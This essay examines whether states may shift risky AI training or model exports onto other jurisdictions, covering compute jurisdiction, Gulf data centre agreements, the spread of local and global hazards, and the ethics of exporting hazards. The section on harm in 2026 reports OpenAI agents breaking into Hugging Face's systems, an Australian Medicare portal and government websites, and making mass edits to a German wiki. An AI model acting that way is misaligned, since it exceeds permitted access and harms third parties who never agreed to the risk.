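# Whether states may offload risky AI development or model exports onto other jurisdictions

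## What it means for a state to offload AI risk

A state offloads AI risk when it shifts a dangerous AI activity or product to another country, so that people elsewhere bear more of the danger. It might shift the training of a powerful model that it does not allow at home, or export a finished model that it restricts for its own residents. The sending state is where the work or model comes from, and the host state is where the work then happens or where people use the model. Third states are neither, but may still suffer harm. Governments have faced similar choices over toxic waste, pesticides, nuclear plants and research on pathogens, and much of the moral and legal argument about offloading AI risk comes from those cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the dangers of AI at issue, which range from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that operate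 outside anyone's control.

### Models, compute and jurisdiction

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Developers train one on specialised chips in a data centre, a building that supplies the chips with large amounts of power. They feed text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and each time the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. The training run is the calculation that produces the weights. Its main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After some further, cheaper training, the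 developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights for download (an "open-weight" release) or by keeping them on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet. "Compute" means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they do.

These parts can be in different countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that most AI developers rent their compute. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market. An American company can own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to a developer in Brazil whose customers live in Kenya.

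Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules. It covers the state's territory and, under the nationality principle, its citizens and companies when they act abroad, so several governments may have a legal claim over the same data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that US companies operated 18% of them. By investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity, the US share was 48%. This figure is rough, since they could identify no operator for projects worth about a third of the total. They also warn that a government with a legal claim may still be unable to cut off a customer or get at the data, because that depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing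 agreements.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, ranks these claims to jurisdiction in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). When claims compete, the state with the territory prevails. If two states both have jurisdiction over a hazardous activity, each must meet the duties of prevention. These duties also apply to a state that controls a territory without legal title, as South Africa once controlled Namibia. A country can therefore still have jurisdiction over a training run abroad if one of its companies operates the site.

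### The definition and the forms it covers

Offloading has three elements: an act or deliberate omission by a state, a hazard the state would otherwise host or restrict, and a shift of risk to others.

A state can offload AI risk through a grant, a loan, an export licence, a sale or a treaty. Failing to act counts as offloading only if the government knows what is leaving the country, has the legal power to stop it or attach conditions, and decides not to use that power.

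The International Law Commission's notion of risk works for describing the hazard. It combines the probability of an accident with the size of the harm, so it covers both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of less serious harm. It is also objective, because it depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot avoid it by failing to investigate. The phrase "host or restrict", however, covers two different cases. If the state would otherwise have hosted the run, sending it abroad moves a danger that would have existed anyway. Sending it abroad creates a new danger if the state would have forbidden the run and nobody else would have funded it.

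Risk has shifted when anyone outside the sending state, whether in the host state or a third state, bears more risk than they would have without the transfer. The sending state need not become safer or want to be rid of the danger. A government may shift risk by backing a data centre in the Gulf even if its reason is cheap electricity rather than fear of the training run. The definition is therefore broad, and calling a transfer "offloading" does not by itself condemn it.

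International law already contains a roughly similar rule. Under Article 195 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), states that take measures against marine pollution must not transfer the damage or hazard to another area, directly or indirectly. The rule applies when a state is protecting itself, which is also when it is most tempted to offload risk, and it applies regardless of motive. But it covers only marine pollution and refers to areas rather than states, so it is a precedent only for the general idea that states should not offload risk.

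In AI the transfer can take several forms, and they differ in how much say the sending state keeps.

Hosting a training run abroad moves the development work itself to another jurisdiction. The sending state may pay for the run or allow one of its companies to carry it out, and it often keeps some legal control through that company.

If a foreign developer rents chips located in the sending state, the model is trained there and only the finished weights leave. If the chips are in a third country, neither the training run nor the model has to enter the state whose company owns the chips. The rental can at least be stopped before training finishes. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, extended its reporting rules to foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large training run.

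Selling chips gives buyers the means to develop AI but leaves them to choose the project. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical goods that a seller can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. A government therefore has the most influence at the point of sale and much less after delivery.

A state can also export the model, either as weights or as access. With access, the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which it cannot do once the customer has the weights. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, reduces this difference but does not remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even from models whose weights nobody has released.

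Last, a state can tolerate the departure of firms. It does nothing, and the work goes.

### Trade, benefit-sharing, leakage and circumvention

Most cross-border business in AI is not offloading, because it involves no hazard. For example, a company that sells a translation model abroad on the same terms as at home exports nothing that its government would hold back.

Sharing benefits is harder to distinguish from offloading, since both may involve transferring the same thing. Sastry and colleagues list the redistribution of AI development between countries among the things that compute policy could do, and some countries have good reason to want it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud chips, which found that a small number of countries host most advanced AI compute and that many have little or none.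 A government in one of the countries with little or none may have been asking for a data centre. A workable test is whether the sending state would allow the same activity at home under the same supervision. If it would, the transfer looks like sharing. If it would not, the transfer is still offloading, even if it also brings real benefits.

Leakage occurs when strict rules at home cause an activity to move to laxer jurisdictions, whether or not the state wants it to. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one place may move their work to another with fewer rules. He gives no data on how often this happens. Leakage becomes offloading when the government foresees it and could act against it, but lets it happen.

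When developers circumvent a state's rules, they act against that state's will. The US export rules of October 2022 barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. If a Chinese developer gets around such rules by training in Southeast Asia, the United States has not offloaded the risk, because it was trying to prevent the work. That would change if US officials knew about the route, could close it, and deliberately left it open.

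### Five cases

| Case | Act or deliberate omission of the state | Hazard it would host or restrict | More risk for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state bans a run at home and funds it abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A firm leaves unasked | Only if the state knew, could have acted and chose not to | Yes, if home rules would have held the work back | Usually |
| A state sells chips to a poorly supervised buyer | Yes | Depends on the quantity and the likely use | Yes, if the hazard is there |
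| A laboratory publishes weights that anyone can download | Only if the state could have stopped it and chose not to | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Yes, in every country |
| A state moves a run to a country with stricter supervision | Yes | Yes | Depends on how far the danger falls |

A state clearly offloads AI risk when it bans a training run at home but funds the same kind of run abroad. By banning the run, the state has declared it too dangerous. The foreign run might not happen without the state's money, in which case the funding increases the risk to the host state and, if the model could do harm at a distance, to everyone, including the funding state's own people.

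When a firm leaves a country without being asked to, it is engaging in what *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) calls "regulatory flight", where organisations decline to develop a technology in regions with stringent rules. Whether the state has offloaded the risk depends on whether its government chose not to act. The government may have no power to stop the firm from leaving, and if the firm moves its registration as well as its engineers, the state also loses jurisdiction over it under the nationality principle. Some legislators do try to reach such firms. To prevent circumvention, Recital 22 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the Act to providers in other countries, but only as far as they intend their systems' output for use in the Union. The Act therefore doesn't cover a developer that leaves Europe and sells only elsewhere. Whether the EU chose to leave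 that gap or could not lawfully close it is open to dispute.

In the chip sale, the state clearly acts, at least if it sells the chips itself or licenses the sale. It is less clear that the sale creates a hazard, because a chip does no harm on its own. Large-scale training often needs thousands of chips, so a small consignment to a university is ordinary trade, whoever supervises the university. But a consignment large enough for a frontier training run offloads risk if the buyer answers to no regulator and the seller's own government would insist on one at home. On the objective notion of risk, the sale is no safer because the seller never asked what the buyer planned.

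Published weights fit the definition awkwardly. They have no particular destination, and the sending state's own residents can download them too, so the release spreads risk without relieving anyone of it. The release is also final, since developers cannot revise their training choices once the weights are public, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that copies become hard to trace as versions multiply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced downloadable models only several months behind the best proprietary systems. A private laboratory's release counts as offloading by a state only where the government could have prevented it and deliberately chose not to, or where the government owns the laboratory.

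The move to stricter supervision shows that a transfer can lower risk, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an accident during the run would do 100 units of harm in the country where the run takes place, 10 in the other country involved and 10 in third states. If the chance of an accident at home is 2%, the expected harm is 2.0 units for the sending state, 0.2 for the future host and 0.2 for third states, or 2.4 in total. Suppose the host's better regulator reduces the chance to 0.5% once the run moves. Expected harm then falls to 0.05 units for the sending state and 0.05 for third states, but rises to 0.5 for the host. The total has fallen by three quarters, but the transfer is still offloading because the host's people bear more risk than before, and they have a fair complaint if nobody asked them. The host's expected harm also falls only if the chance of an accident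 drops below 0.2%, in which case no risk has shifted to anyone.

If the accident would instead harm all countries alike, wherever the run took place, the same drop from 2% to 0.5% cuts every country's risk to a quarter of what it was and shifts no risk from one country to another. In either case, strict law lowers the chance of an accident only if the host's officials can get into the data centre and stop the run. Where a foreign company operates the site, Richardson and colleagues' distinction between a legal claim and actual control applies to the host government too.

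## Which dangers move with a data centre and which do not

A local hazard falls mainly on people near the data centre or elsewhere in the host state, while a global hazard can reach any country, wherever the developer trains the model. A government that sends a dangerous project abroad therefore protects its own people only from the local hazards. They still face the global ones, and they now depend on another country's officials to limit them.

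Moving the site can still raise or lower the chance of an accident, because guards, inspectors and engineers differ from place to place. For each main danger of a frontier data centre, the table shows where the harm falls and what a move changes.

| Danger | Where the harm falls | What changes when the site moves |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water demand | Mostly near the site, though carbon emissions affect every country | The host's grid and water supply carry the load |
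| Military attack on the site | Near the site, and on customers who rely on it | The host's people face the attack, and the host's enemies decide how likely it is |
| Theft of weights | Anywhere, once a thief has the file | The chance of a theft |
| Misuse by the host government | Mostly on the host's residents, sometimes on its neighbours | A different government gains legal power over the site |
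| Misuse by criminals | Anywhere | Little, if the developer screens its customers in the same way |
| Models that act outside their instructions | Anywhere the model can reach over a network | The chance of a failure and the speed of the response |

### The Gulf agreements and what exists so far

Much of the recent evidence on local hazards comes from the Gulf. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) sets out the terms that the parties had made public. The UAE plans a campus of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with a power capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an AI company that the UAE effectively controls, is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia,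 Cisco and SoftBank. This phase should hold around 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 such chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies operating there.

The Saudi plan centres on HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company that expects a first delivery of 18,000 Nvidia chips and projects 6.6 GW of capacity. Chavez gives 2030 as the date for that figure, while Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, describes it as a target for the next decade.

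Most of this capacity does not exist yet. At the end of 2024 the Gulf had around 1 GW of data centres installed or under construction, mainly for ordinary cloud computing, according to an industry count that Alexander cites. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should start up in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes them as almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), published in the region in late October, calls the first phase's progress unclear and says that everything after it is still only planned.

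### Electricity, water and war

Running at full load, the planned five-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, a quarter of the UAE's current consumption. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, including about 3 for its data centres, according to figures in The National. The campus's one-gigawatt first phase would need nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, almost three times as much as all the country's present data centres. The UAE is building a solar and battery project and a gas-fired plant that would each deliver 1 GW around the clock, which together would cover at most two of the five gigawatts.

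Heat adds to the electricity demand. Alexander reports that data centres in the region draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment, against a world average of 1.54, and that fresh water for cooling is scarce. He also counts the lack of opposition from Gulf residents as an advantage. The state subsidises their electricity, so data centres do not raise their bills, and political protest is rare. But where people seldom protest about anything, the lack of protest against data centres is weak evidence that they accept the burden.

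*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centres and that legislators in some states want statewide ones. People there object to the centres' electricity and water use, their effect on local prices and the small number of jobs they create. These hazards are local, so building a data centre in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia moves them to Abu Dhabi.

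*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* attempts to measure such shifts across 247 AI data centre projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates that 1.78 billion litres of fresh water use moved across borders in the first year, or about 700 Olympic swimming pools in total. Its carbon estimates need checking before anyone relies on them, because the abstract gives a median difference between sites of 348 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while even a coal plant emits only about one kilogram.

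Military attack is another local hazard. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

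Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. An American data centre can therefore make its host a target for the sender's enemies. It is hard to tell how much danger it adds, because Iran was already attacking these countries.

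Emirati officials are now reworking the plan, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering underground buildings. Three sources said the redesign includes air defences, and one expected it to include backup power and cooling. Spreading the sites out might limit the damage from a single strike, but it costs more. Each site needs its own grid connection, and The National points out that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Spreading them out also brings the hazard to more places.

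The Brookings paper sorts the dangers of foreign sites into four groups: theft or sabotage, the host's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. It says that an agreement with the host cannot guarantee the safety of the buildings, but that the parties might at least negotiate over legal access. It considers which equipment and kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions, and does not conclude that the United States should keep all its data centres at home. This approach is sensible, because answering users' requests works better near the users, while a training run can take place almost anywhere. But the paper is a plan for later research and does not estimate how likely or severe any of the dangers are. It also takes the viewpoint of American security, so it treats an attack mainly as the loss of an American asset and says little about the people who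 live near the data centre.

A state that places its data centres abroad might overlook that it can still be exposed to some of the local danger. If much of its computing is in the Gulf, it may have to commit its military to defending the Gulf, and the host gains leverage over it in a dispute.

### Host governments and thieves

Misuse by the host government mainly harms its own residents. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, a think-tank analysis from shortly before the war, reports that police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use AI to analyse faces and behaviour through thousands of cameras. It warns that such systems could further restrict political speech in states that punish dissent severely, and that a government could divert civilian chips to military programmes. Such a diversion could also endanger neighbouring countries.

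These surveillance systems do not depend on the new campus, and a government can rent computing power abroad. Hosting a data centre gives the government more capacity at home and legal authority over whatever runs there. Brookings notes that governments may be able to compel companies on their territory to disclose data or change how they operate. However, Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies" would place a foreign customer's data under the law of the customer's own country.

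Whether a thief can steal a model's weights depends on the data centre's building and staff, and on the intelligence services active in the country. A thief who succeeds can copy the file and run the model wherever there are enough chips. Moving the newest weights to a poorly guarded site therefore raises the danger for everyone, including the state that sent them.

Security arrangements differ even within one country. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and export controls, with a joint compliance committee and financial penalties. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate chips and weights from the rest of the building. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025. Later that year, according to CSIS, the US government closed part of that gap by attaching strict security and reporting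 requirements to its approval of chip exports to G42 and HUMAIN.

### The case for building there

Developers still have practical reasons to build in the Gulf. Projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for a connection to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years for electricity. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, which The National considers a bigger advantage than the energy itself. But Brookings notes that the United States as a whole connects new sites faster than most countries.

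Energy in the Gulf is also cheap. According to Alexander, Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project in October 2025 at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest price on record for a solar plant. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, while a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries. Alexander recounts that Amodei changed course in 2025 and told his staff that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money.

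Gulf states want to host data centres so that they can earn money from something other than oil, sell their energy in a new form and rely less on low-skilled foreign labour. In exchange for advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. CSIS describes the result as mutual dependence, in which American companies rely on Gulf energy and capital and Gulf states rely on American technology. The United States wants to keep the region from building on Chinese technology instead.

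Alexander wrote most of his paper before the war, and the Baker Institute at Rice University released it without editorial review. He still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. Energy, money and strategic position may well justify the local hazards, provided the people who face them share in the gains. But cheap electricity does not reduce the chance that a model trained there causes harm in a third country.

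### Where harm landed in 2026

Criminals can use a model from any country where they can reach it over the internet, so moving its servers to another continent would not protect people from scams run with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that since February 2024 the company had broken up more than 40 networks that violated its rules, including scammers, hackers and covert influence campaigns. This is OpenAI's own count of the networks it caught, so the true number is unknown.

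The same holds for models that act outside their instructions. Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools such as web browsers. In July, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

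Australia waited much longer to be told. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the public tip-off address of the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Australian officials added to it.

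OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own systems, and it learned who was responsible within days of announcing it. Australia had not detected the breach, so it depended entirely on a foreign company's decision to disclose it.

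The agents reached at least five Australian federal and state government websites. They also made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, whose volunteer moderators had to start deleting pages, according to independent researchers cited in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the wiki edits only after journalists reported them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

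In the United States, the affected bodies included the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to press reports cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide and still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe case.

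Harm therefore occurred in the developer's own country and in countries that had no part in the tests. These accounts link the agents to a company but don't identify the data centre, so they are evidence of how far harm can spread and can't establish whether one host would be safer than another. The known damage was also modest. Further argument is needed to show that a breached statistics portal makes the catastrophes that worry governments most any more likely, though both kinds of harm could cross a border in the same way.

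Australian cybersecurity agencies want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be able to train models in Australia, so that the government gains "access and influence", Information Age reports. This makes some sense, because Australia faces the global hazards wherever the training happens, and a site on its territory would at least give it legal power over the work. But the site would also bring the local hazards, and it would not by itself have kept an agent out of the Medicare portal.

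### A worked example

A transfer can serve the sending state and still leave the world worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run at home carries 1.0 unit of expected global harm, of which the sending state's people bear 0.2 and other countries bear 0.8. The run also carries 0.3 units of local harm, all of which falls on the sending state. The sending state's total harm is therefore 0.5 units, and the world's is 1.3.

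Now the state moves the run abroad. The host bears the 0.3 units of local harm, and the global harm is multiplied by a factor k, which is above 1 if the work is supervised less well than at home and below 1 if it is supervised better. The sending state's burden becomes 0.2 × k and the world's becomes k + 0.3.

| | Sending state | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at home | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
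| Abroad, k = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Abroad, k = 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Abroad, k = 2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Abroad, k = 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Abroad, k = 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The sending state gains from a transfer if k is below 2.5, but the world gains only if k is below 1. Between those values, the state has a selfish reason to make a transfer that increases total harm. At k = 2, for example, its own burden falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the world's rises from 1.3 to 2.3.

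In general, the sender gains when k is below 1 + L/(sG), where L is the local harm, G is the global harm if the data centre stays at home, and s is the sender's share of the global harm. If that share were a twentieth instead of a fifth, the sender would gain at any k below 7. A small country, which bears little of a worldwide disaster, can therefore gain from the transfer even if supervision abroad is much worse.

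Suppose the host also bears a fifth of the global harm, so that it bears 0.2 while the run stays in the sending state. Once the run moves, the host bears 0.3 in local harm plus its share of the global harm. Even if the move eliminated the global harm, the host would bear 0.3 instead of 0.2. On these numbers, no standard of supervision makes hosting worthwhile for safety alone, so the host needs some other benefit, such as revenue, chips or influence.

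The model leaves out those benefits and the value of the AI system itself. It also assumes that the run would otherwise go ahead at home. If the run would not otherwise happen, funding it abroad at k = 2 adds 0.4 units to the sender's burden instead of reducing it by 0.1, and adds 2.3 units to the world's burden.

Local harm could also differ from 0.3. It would be higher next to an air base in a war and lower in an empty region with spare electricity, and some of it may fall on the sending state through disrupted services or a promise to defend the site. Expected values also do not distinguish a frequent small loss from a tiny chance of an irreversible disaster when their averages are equal.

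The hardest number to estimate is k. Brookings names the dangers of foreign sites but doesn't measure them. The contrast between Microsoft's agreement with G42 and the more limited arrangements for Stargate UAE suggests that k could differ between two projects in the same country. A government that claims its transfer is safe would have to estimate k for the particular site, operator and contract.

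## Whether a state may send abroad a risk it refuses at home

A transfer can lower the world's total risk and still wrong the people who end up with more of it, so even a reliable estimate of k would not settle whether the transfer is morally acceptable. Philosophers took up that question when companies were moving hazardous factories to poorer countries with weaker safety laws. The best-known discussion is "Exporting Hazards" (*Ethics*, 1981), by the American political philosopher Henry Shue. It applies the ordinary principle that people must not harm others to dangers that companies send across borders.

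The asbestos trade of the 1970s illustrates the conditions behind the debate. The American company Amatex made asbestos textiles in two Mexican border towns, Agua Prieta and Ciudad Juárez. Multinational Monitor (1978) reports that these plants supplied about 2 million pounds of the textiles to the United States in 1975, a quarter of American asbestos textile imports. In March 1977, a newspaper reporter visited the Agua Prieta plant with an industrial health specialist. Asbestos waste clung to the fence and lay on the dirt road where children walked to school. Inside, asbestos covered the floor and caked the machines, and workers in part of the factory wore no respirators.

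Applied to a government, the moral argument against exporting hazards has four premises:

1. The activity seriously endangers people.
2. The state has judged the danger unacceptable for its own people.
3. Foreigners have the same claim not to be harmed as the state's own people.
4. By moving the activity, the state imposes the danger on foreigners and does not merely fail to prevent it.

If all four are true, the state has a strong moral reason not to move the activity. Anyone who defends the transfer has to show that something outweighs this reason, such as the host's consent or its gains from the project.

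### How dangerous the activity must be

Almost everything a country does exposes foreigners to some risk. Haines (2019) notes that one country's transport emits greenhouse gases that affect others, and that its demand for fish can deplete another's stocks. Haines reasons that if it is wrong to knowingly harm people without justification, it is also wrong to expose them to a non-negligible risk of harm without justification or their consent.

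The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette thinks pollution violates human rights if it measurably increases deaths or serious injuries, especially if some groups are harmed far more than others, but not if it never causes anything worse than a cough. *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice* (Shrader-Frechette 2007) adds that the standard should be stricter for threats that are more severe, more probable or more immediate. She writes about pollution within the United States, but her test doesn't depend on the victim's nationality.

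The Agua Prieta plant easily meets either threshold. It is harder to tell whether a frontier training run does, because there is no record of deaths from past runs and the worst fears concern a disaster that has never happened. Regulators in this position can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a safe technology, which hurts its producers, or accepting a dangerous one, which hurts the public. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, regulators should often worry more about hurting the public. She notes that experts had called an accident like Chernobyl highly improbable before it happened. Her opponents answer that guarding against worst cases is expensive and holds back progress.

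Exporting the activity makes regulators' incentives worse. Domestic companies lose money and complain if regulators wrongly stop a safe project, but if regulators wrongly let a dangerous one go abroad, many of the victims live in the host state and can't vote in the country that made the decision.

### The World Bank memo

The most notorious argument on the other side is economic. In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that asked whether the Bank should encourage more dirty industries to move to less developed countries, and gave three reasons why it should (Summers 1991, *The Lawrence Summers Memo*).

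One argument was that economists measure the cost of damage to health by the earnings people lose when they fall ill or die. By that measure, a given amount of pollution costs least in the country with the lowest wages.

The memo also argued that the first units of pollution probably do little damage and later units do more, so clean countries can absorb pollution with less added damage than dirty ones. Suppose damage equals the square of the amount of pollution, and that a rich country has 10 units and a poor one has 2. Moving one unit cuts the rich country's damage from 100 to 81 and raises the poor country's from 4 to 9, so total damage falls by 14. The memo concluded that thinly populated African countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted".

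The remaining reason was that people want a clean environment more as they grow richer. A substance that slightly raises the odds of prostate cancer will cause more concern where men live long enough to get it than where a fifth of children die before age five. The memo added that much of the worry over industrial smoke is about visibility, and that trade in goods whose production spoils the view could make both sides better off.

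Summers probably did not write the memo. Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) reports that Lant Pritchett, a young economist on his staff, wrote the text as part of a seven-page critique of a draft Bank report. The draft had claimed that free trade would necessarily improve the environment in developing countries. Pritchett says he meant the passage as an "ironic aside" and that somebody later took it out of context and leaked it as a policy proposal. Summers took responsibility and later told the *New Yorker* that the basic sentiment was "obviously all wrong". According to Johnson's *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, the controversy revived in 1999 when President Clinton nominated him as Treasury Secretary.

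The memo's reasoning is common enough in economics to need an answer, whatever its author intended. One objection is that the gains may not be shared. In the example above, the rich country could pay the poor one 5 for its loss and still be 14 ahead, but the calculation doesn't require it to. A policy that raises the world total may therefore leave the people near the waste uncompensated for their loss. In *Economic Analysis, Moral Philosophy, and Public Policy*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson use the memo to bring out assumptions that economists seldom state. The argument assumes that what people would agree to is a guide to what is good for them, and that policies should be judged by welfare alone, without regard to fairness or rights.

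*Ethics dumped*, a blunter critique on India Environment Portal, treats the memo as an example of choosing to ignore the people who live where others send their waste, or to value their lives less. That describes the wage argument well, but it is less fair to the argument about rising damage, which would apply even if everyone earned the same.

The memo's last paragraph, which is harder to dismiss, warned that objections to moving pollution, such as those based on moral reasons and intrinsic rights, could also be used against every Bank proposal for freer trade. Left Business Observer, a left-wing newsletter, agreed completely, presumably because it was willing to reject those proposals too. Someone who objects to exporting hazards but supports trade in general needs a reason to treat the two differently. One plausible reason is that exporting hazards can seriously endanger people who have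 not agreed to the risk, which most trade does not do.

For AI, the economic case depends on the type of hazard. It has some force for electricity and water, because a grid with spare capacity can supply a new data centre at a lower cost than a strained one. It has no force for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Training the model in a country with few data centres would not reduce the damage, which might fall on rich and poor countries alike.

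### What a refusal at home proves

When a state seems to refuse an activity, it has often only made it more expensive. The argument against exporting hazards instead assumes that the state has found the activity too dangerous for its own people. In 1975 the US workplace safety agency proposed cutting the limit for arsenic in factory air from 500 micrograms per cubic metre to 4. According to Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, the mining company Asarco chose not to pay for the changes this would require at its old smelter and invested in one in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, where safety rules were looser. The American government had decided that workers should breathe less arsenic, but it had not decided to ban smelting it.

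This weakens the case against moving a smelter as such, but strengthens the case against moving one without the protections, because the US agency's finding about how arsenic affects the human body applies to Mexican workers too.

A state can also refuse a risk for political reasons. Shrader-Frechette reports that by 1990 only 10 to 12 percent of Americans in one poll would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or a hazardous waste site, and that public opposition had defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the previous ten years. She argues that industry's explanation, public ignorance and paranoia, is too simple, and that ordinary people are often more rational about such risks than experts admit. Governments are also inconsistent about risk. At the time, American safety rules for cars assumed spending of $30,000 for each life saved, while rules for steelworks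 assumed $5 million. Something rejected under the steelworks standard might have been approved under the car standard, so a ban alone is weak evidence of how dangerous something is.

Some American counties' moratoriums on data centres are a similar case, since another place may have good reason to weigh the local burdens differently. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson proposed a test for such differences, which *Captain Planet Takes on Hazard Transfer* (Giampetro-Meyer, 2009) applies to toxic exports. Under this test, a practice is permissible abroad only if people in the home country would accept it if their own country were at the host's level of economic development, and only if it respects core values such as human dignity and basic rights.

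Giampetro-Meyer first applies the test to wages. A company that pays $10 an hour in the United States and $3 in Mexico probably passes if $3 is a living wage there, since the United States had no federal minimum wage until 1938. She finds the test much harder to apply when a company ships old electronics to a poor country for recycling. Its managers are supposed to ask whether Americans would once have accepted the same thing, but they can only guess, because the United States always exported such hazards and was never a dumping ground for them. She therefore proposes further questions for managers to ask.

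When Donaldson's test is applied to AI, a country that badly needs investment may reasonably accept a power plant that a richer one would refuse, but poverty is no reason to accept weaker protection for model weights. A theft would be just as dangerous, and the developer can afford the guards. Donaldson designed the test for differences in economic development, and some of the likeliest hosts are not poor. The UAE differs from the United States more in its political system and its supervision of companies than in its wealth.

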